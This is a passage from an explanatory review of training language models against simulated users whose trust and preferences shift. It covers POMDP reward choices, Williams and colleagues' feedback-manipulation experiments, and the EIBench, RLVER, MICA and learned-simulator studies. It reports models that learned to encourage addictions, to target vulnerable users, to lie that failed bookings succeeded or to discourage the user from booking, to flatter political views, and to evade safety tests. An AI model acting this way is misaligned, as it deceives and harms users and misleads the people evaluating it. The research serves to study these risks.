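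A developer can also use a fixed reward to judge the outcome if only trust has changed. A patient who comes to trust an assistant may follow its advice on a medicine more often, but she wants to be well just as much as before. Her trust is a belief about the assistant, so the developer can include it in the hidden state and keep her health as the reward. This separation fails if the developer learns the reward only from her ratings and trust raises them, much as reliance does in Oberman's model. The learning method will then treat the higher ratings as a change in what she wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct, but this requires some way of knowing what the correct beliefs are.

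Changes in preferences cause no problem if the same policy is best under all of them. The modeller needs the dynamic-reward form when the system can affect what the user wants, the best policy depends on which of her possible preferences is used to judge it, and the modeller wants to know which policy is good for her.

A modeller who adds the user's preferences to the hidden state of a POMDP still has to choose which reward to maximise. The obvious choice is to score each moment by the user's preferences at that moment, which is Real-time Reward. The recommender that alternated between "kale" and "chocolate" worked this way, since its reward was the user's engagement at the time.

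A companion app would face both problems, because it can't observe the woman's preferences and it's unclear whether it should serve her initial or current ones. Suppose the app assigns a probability of 0.7 to her having already come to prefer the companion. By her current preferences, another inviting week is worth an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 points, and a plain week 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.9. By her initial preferences, the inviting week is worth 2 points and the plain week 6, whatever the probability that she has changed.

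## What do language models learn from simulated users whose trust can be moved?

The woman with the companion app is an invented example, small enough to solve by hand. To find out what a language model learns when its reward depends on a user's state, researchers need thousands of conversations with users who react to what it writes. Using real people would be expensive, and unethical if the model might learn to give harmful advice, so researchers have a second language model play the user.

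### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a language model in the user's role rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second, and used the updated model in the next round.

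| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Feels a strong urge to gamble, drink or steal, and rates encouragement highly | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or a room, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim the booking worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure about a risky step, such as trying cigarettes, and gives higher ratings after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
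| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wonders about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. The same training also made larger models from another family, Gemma-2, much more harmful.

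These conversations last only one or two exchanges, so the model has little time to build trust. In the therapy setting, the hidden fact is the kind of reply the user will reward, which stays fixed, like the user's type in Wan and colleagues' model. The booking setting depends on trust the user already has, since a lie about the booking earns a good rating only if the user believes it.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their setup are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and the users in the advice setting enjoy the harmful step. The experiment therefore can't show how often real feedback would teach a model to do harm, but the researchers argue that it may take only a small minority of users who enjoy the harmful step.

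### Singling out two users in a hundred

To test this, they made only some of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning that these users rewarded encouragement of their bad habits. The others rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with a user profile, and the vulnerable users' profiles included traits such as following suggestions without question. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

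The profiles made it much easier for the model to identify vulnerable users. When 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds that a given user is vulnerable are 1 to 49. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much reward with a vulnerable user as it loses with anyone else. The reply then increases expected reward only if the model has a clue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A profile that comes close to describing the user as gullible can provide such a clue.

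Williams and colleagues also tried less obvious clues, this time with half the users vulnerable.

- When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red, and learned it faster than it had with the gullible profiles. The researchers suggest that an explicit sign of gullibility may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
- When there was no profile and the opening messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two.
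- When the opening messages were identical, the model could learn about the user only from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

In the last result, nobody gave the model a variable for vulnerability, so it learned to use a hidden state implicitly, as described earlier. The base rate also matters. If a model kept those two rates when only 2% of users were vulnerable, about 93% of its harmful conversations would be with users who weren't, and most of those would lower its reward, so training would probably make it more cautious. The experiments therefore don't show that a model could pick out 2% of users from conversation alone.

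### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. These tests also failed to detect the model that targeted 2% of users. It scored the same as the original model because the test questions didn't contain the clues that set off its harmful behaviour.

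The other safeguard was a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which read each conversation and removed it from the training data if the assistant had done something harmful. This filter often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had worked and learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter missed, although it caught most of the blatant cases.

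The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer looking for openly hostile plans would rarely find one. The model may have arrived at the advice in some other way, since written reasoning can be a poor guide to what produces an answer.

Cheng et al. and Sharma et al. both later found that real users can give higher ratings to conversations that may harm them, which makes the central assumption more plausible. Williams et al. also cite an experiment by Wen et al. in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people who checked their answers.

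Models can now be trained over longer conversations. In 2024, Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two steps. By 2026, researchers working on emotional support were training models on conversations of up to 30 turns.

### A user with scores for anger and trust

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose trust changes during the conversation. The benchmark has 2,222 scenarios of four kinds: comforting someone, refusing an unreasonable demand, making up for a mistake, and getting to know a stranger. A language model plays the user and keeps two scores from 0 to 100, one for anger or other negative emotion and one for trust. After each reply from the assistant, it updates both scores and writes the user's next message. The assistant sees the message but not the scores,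 so it faces a POMDP.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the transition model as instructions in plain language. Under these instructions, one kind sentence must not cause a jump in trust. A generic gesture changes a score by 1 or 2 points, a reply that addresses the user's actual concern by 3 to 5, and one that shifts the user's position by 6 to 8. Only rare events, such as an insult or a breakthrough, may change it by up to 10. A tactic starts to lose its effect after the second or third use, and vague niceties have less effect when anger is above 60.

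Other instructions act as an observation model, describing how the user's hidden state affects their messages. A user with anger above 60 writes sharp, clipped messages, one with trust below 20 can be short and cold, and one with trust above 60 may soften and share more.

These rules determine which strategies can work. If a user's trust starts at 15 and the target is 50, the assistant must gain an average of more than 4 points per turn over at most eight turns. Generic kindness adds at most 2 points per turn, or 16 in total even if repetition never weakens it, so it can't reach the target alone. This doesn't show whether real people are as hard to win over. The step sizes are instructions that a language model interprets, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated their robot's transition model from people's trust ratings.

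The repetition rule also means the two scores alone don't satisfy the Markov assumption, since a user who has already heard three apologies will react less to a fourth. The full state is the scores plus the transcript, which the simulator can use.

### Three ways to reward a better mood

For each scenario, Zhu and colleagues set a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. The assistant's score on each scale is the share of the distance it covers:

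score = (final value − starting value) ÷ (target value − starting value).

A move towards failure gets a negative score in the same way, and the reward is the average of the two scores. For example, if anger falls from 75 to 60 with a target of 30, the anger score is 0.33. If trust rises from 15 to 36 with a target of 50, the trust score is 0.60, and the reward is 0.47. Each score stops at 1, so the assistant gains nothing by raising trust beyond the target. A planner rewarded for trust without a ceiling would lack this sensible limit.

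A final score doesn't show which replies helped. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate each reply's gain, which is the fall in the simulated user's anger plus the rise in trust, divided by 200. They then add 15 × (this reply's gain − average gain per reply) to the credit the reply gets from the whole conversation. For example, a reply that lowers anger by 4 and raises trust by 6 has a gain of 0.05. If the average gain is 0.02, the reply gets 0.45 extra credit. These adjustments add up to zero over a conversation, so they only move credit between replies.

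With feedback after every reply, training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from −22.4 to +22.4 on the benchmark (which multiplies the reward by 100). Training on the final score alone raised it only to −4.9. The simulator reports the user's state after every reply, which removes much of the difficulty that Mladenov and colleagues found with slow hidden changes, but a company training on real conversations would have no such report.

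*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. Its simulated users come from SAGE, an earlier test in which a language model plays someone with a personality, a goal and a hidden intention. The user has one emotion score from 0 to 100, and the reward is the final score divided by 100.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, describe the user by three unmet needs: to be understood, to have their feelings acknowledged and to get help in moving forward. These needs are coordinates *x*, *y* and *z*, and at zero all three are met. The reward for a reply is how much closer it brings the user to that point:

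reward = distance before the reply − distance after it, where distance = √(x² + y² + z²).

A user at (6, 8, 0) is 10 units away. A reply that halves the second need reduces the distance to 7.2 and receives a reward of 2.8. The training method credits each reply partly for this immediate reward and partly for the discounted sum of this and later rewards, so a question that reduces the distance only three turns later still receives credit.

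Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, as they do in the trust bonus that Guo and colleagues gave their robot, so an assistant can't increase its total reward by upsetting the user and then consoling them. With MICA's discount factor of 0.95, doing so slightly lowers the total. Moving a user from a distance of 10 to 12 and then to 5 gives −2 + 0.95 × 7 = 4.65, compared with 5 for going straight to 5.

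All three methods produced large gains on their own tests.

| | RLVER | MICA | EIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the simulator tracks | Emotion | Three unmet needs | Anger and trust |
| Small model trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Longest training conversation | 10 turns | 15 turns | 8 turns |
| Score on the method's own test | 13.3 → 79.2 | 15.7 → 58.2 | −22.4 → +22.4 |
| Score on another test | 37.8 → 62.1 (everyday chat) | 54.5 → 55.8 (EQ-Bench) | 16.3 → 28.7 (SAGE) |

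Only EIBench has a score for trust. The other two track how the user feels or what the user still needs, which may affect trust but isn't the same thing.

### What does a gain in simulated trust prove?

Suppose that after training, a model can raise a simulated user's trust from 15 to 50, which it could not do before. The model may have become better at helping people, learned what this particular simulator likes, or learned to win people's trust without deserving it any more than before. All three can be partly true of the same model, but testing each requires different evidence.

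Testing a model with a different simulator gives some idea of how much of what it learned is skill at pleasing the one it trained with. Zhu and colleagues trained with Qwen3-Max as the user and then tested with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Trained model | Gain with the training simulator | Gain with the new simulator | Share that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8 | 40.3 | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3 | 13.1 | 52% |

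The larger model outscored all fifteen models on the benchmark's leaderboard when Qwen3-Max played the user, but seven of them outscored it when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user. Each simulator also favoured its own model, so these scores partly reflect simulator bias.

Results on SAGE suggest the same. Wang and colleagues trained a model on SAGE's users and it gained 66 points on that test, whereas the small model trained on EIBench gained 12. The models and training methods differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but practice with the same kind of user as in the test seems to help. MICA's gain was 42.5 points on its own test but only 1.3 on EQ-Bench. EQ-Bench may measure something else, since it consists of questions about emotions rather than a long supportive conversation.

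Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model that judges each reply during training. The final scores on their own test changed by at most 2.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular judge. But all three judges were language models scoring the same three needs, so they could share a bias that people don't have.

The choice of simulated user affects how well a model learns. Wang and colleagues built a more demanding version of their simulated user, which accepted the assistant's approach 33% of the time instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings. When tested on these demanding users, the model trained with them scored 44.7, while the model trained with the easier users scored 59.6. This is probably because reserved users give a weak model too little encouragement to learn from. A developer who chooses simulators by the scores of the models trained with them may therefore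 end up with users who are too easy to win over.

In one check of EIBench, forty-two people played the user in 4,416 comparisons, talking to two models each time and picking the one that handled the situation better. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. That is good agreement, but it covers only the fifteen leaderboard models, not those Zhu and colleagues trained. A simulator can rank ordinary models well and still overrate one trained over thousands of conversations to raise its scores.

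Even a successful trial with people wouldn't distinguish better support from undeserved influence if it measured only how users felt. In one EIBench scenario, a customer demands a refund 35 days after buying a product, past the 14-day limit. The untrained model repeats the policy until the customer's anger reaches 91 and trust falls to 8. The trained model asks what went wrong, promises to report the missing feature and offers a credit, and the customer ends with anger at 52 and trust at 58. The conversation ends before any credit could arrive, so an empty promise could raise trust as much as a genuine one. The simulated customer's state has no variable for whether the assistant keeps its word, so training can't reward warranted trust over unwarranted trust.

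RLVER's training also changed how the model improved users' moods. It used praise and deeper expressions of empathy much more often, but still rarely gave advice. A good counsellor might also listen before advising, but the month-long steering trial showed that warmth can please people without helping them. Wang and colleagues argue that their model didn't game the reward, partly because its higher scores didn't simply come from longer replies. That is little evidence about whether it gamed the reward through praise.

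To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test the trained models with people and measure both trust and something that trust can't influence, such as whether the advice was correct. If trust rose only in the simulation, the model would have learned behaviour specific to the simulator. If people's trust also rose but the advice got no better, the model would have learned to influence people.

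### Simulators trained on real conversations

PUMA's simulated clients and the users in EIBench follow rules written by their designers, but a simulator could instead learn how users react. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained a simulator on about 130,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before writing each message, it produces a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply: a private thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instruction, a reaction (criticism, praise or neither) and a short note on any criticism or praise.

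The training data pairs real user messages with hidden evaluations that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote after reading the conversations, because the original users never recorded what they thought. It labelled about 85% of reactions as neutral and only 1.3% as praise, which leaves little visible evidence of what satisfied users were thinking. The rating measures satisfaction with one reply, not a level of trust that carries over from turn to turn.

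Naous and colleagues then compared the simulator's ratings with those of people who had worked with an assistant on mathematics or on writing a document. The table gives the rank correlations across 909 conversations.

| Size of simulator | Instructed to act as a user | Trained with hidden evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

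Training helped, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for the largest model, and the trained simulators didn't improve with size. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in how people rank conversations. The check also used existing conversations, with assistants that hadn't been trained against the simulator. As with EIBench, agreement could weaken once an assistant learns what raises the ratings.

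The researchers used the simulator to train an assistant, a very small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B. On a separate set of tasks, the share of requirements it met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Those requirements don't depend on the simulated user's opinion, so the rise is some evidence that the assistant gave better help. But an assistant trained with an untrained simulator that supplied its own ratings reached 40.5%, so the more realistic user added less than a percentage point. The clearer advantage was that a simulator that rates replies itself needs no separate judge, which cut the computing needed by more than half.

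More realistic simulators should reduce the risk that a model learns tricks that work only on simulators, but they don't remove the incentive to mislead people and could strengthen it. Naous and colleagues restrict the simulator's private thoughts to things a user could notice, which is right for predicting what users do. But if a model falsely says that a booking succeeded, even a perfect simulation of a traveller who can't see that it failed would rate the response highly. A model trained on that simulation would learn to tell lies that real travellers believe.

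The reward then needs some input that the user can't see. Abdulhai and others (2025), cited by Naous and colleagues, used a separate judge to score each turn, aiming to make assistants less deceptive. The filter in the booking experiment was also such a judge. Williams and colleagues showed it the failed tool call and told it that hiding such an error from the user counted as deception, but it still let through many conversations in which the assistant talked the user out of the trip.
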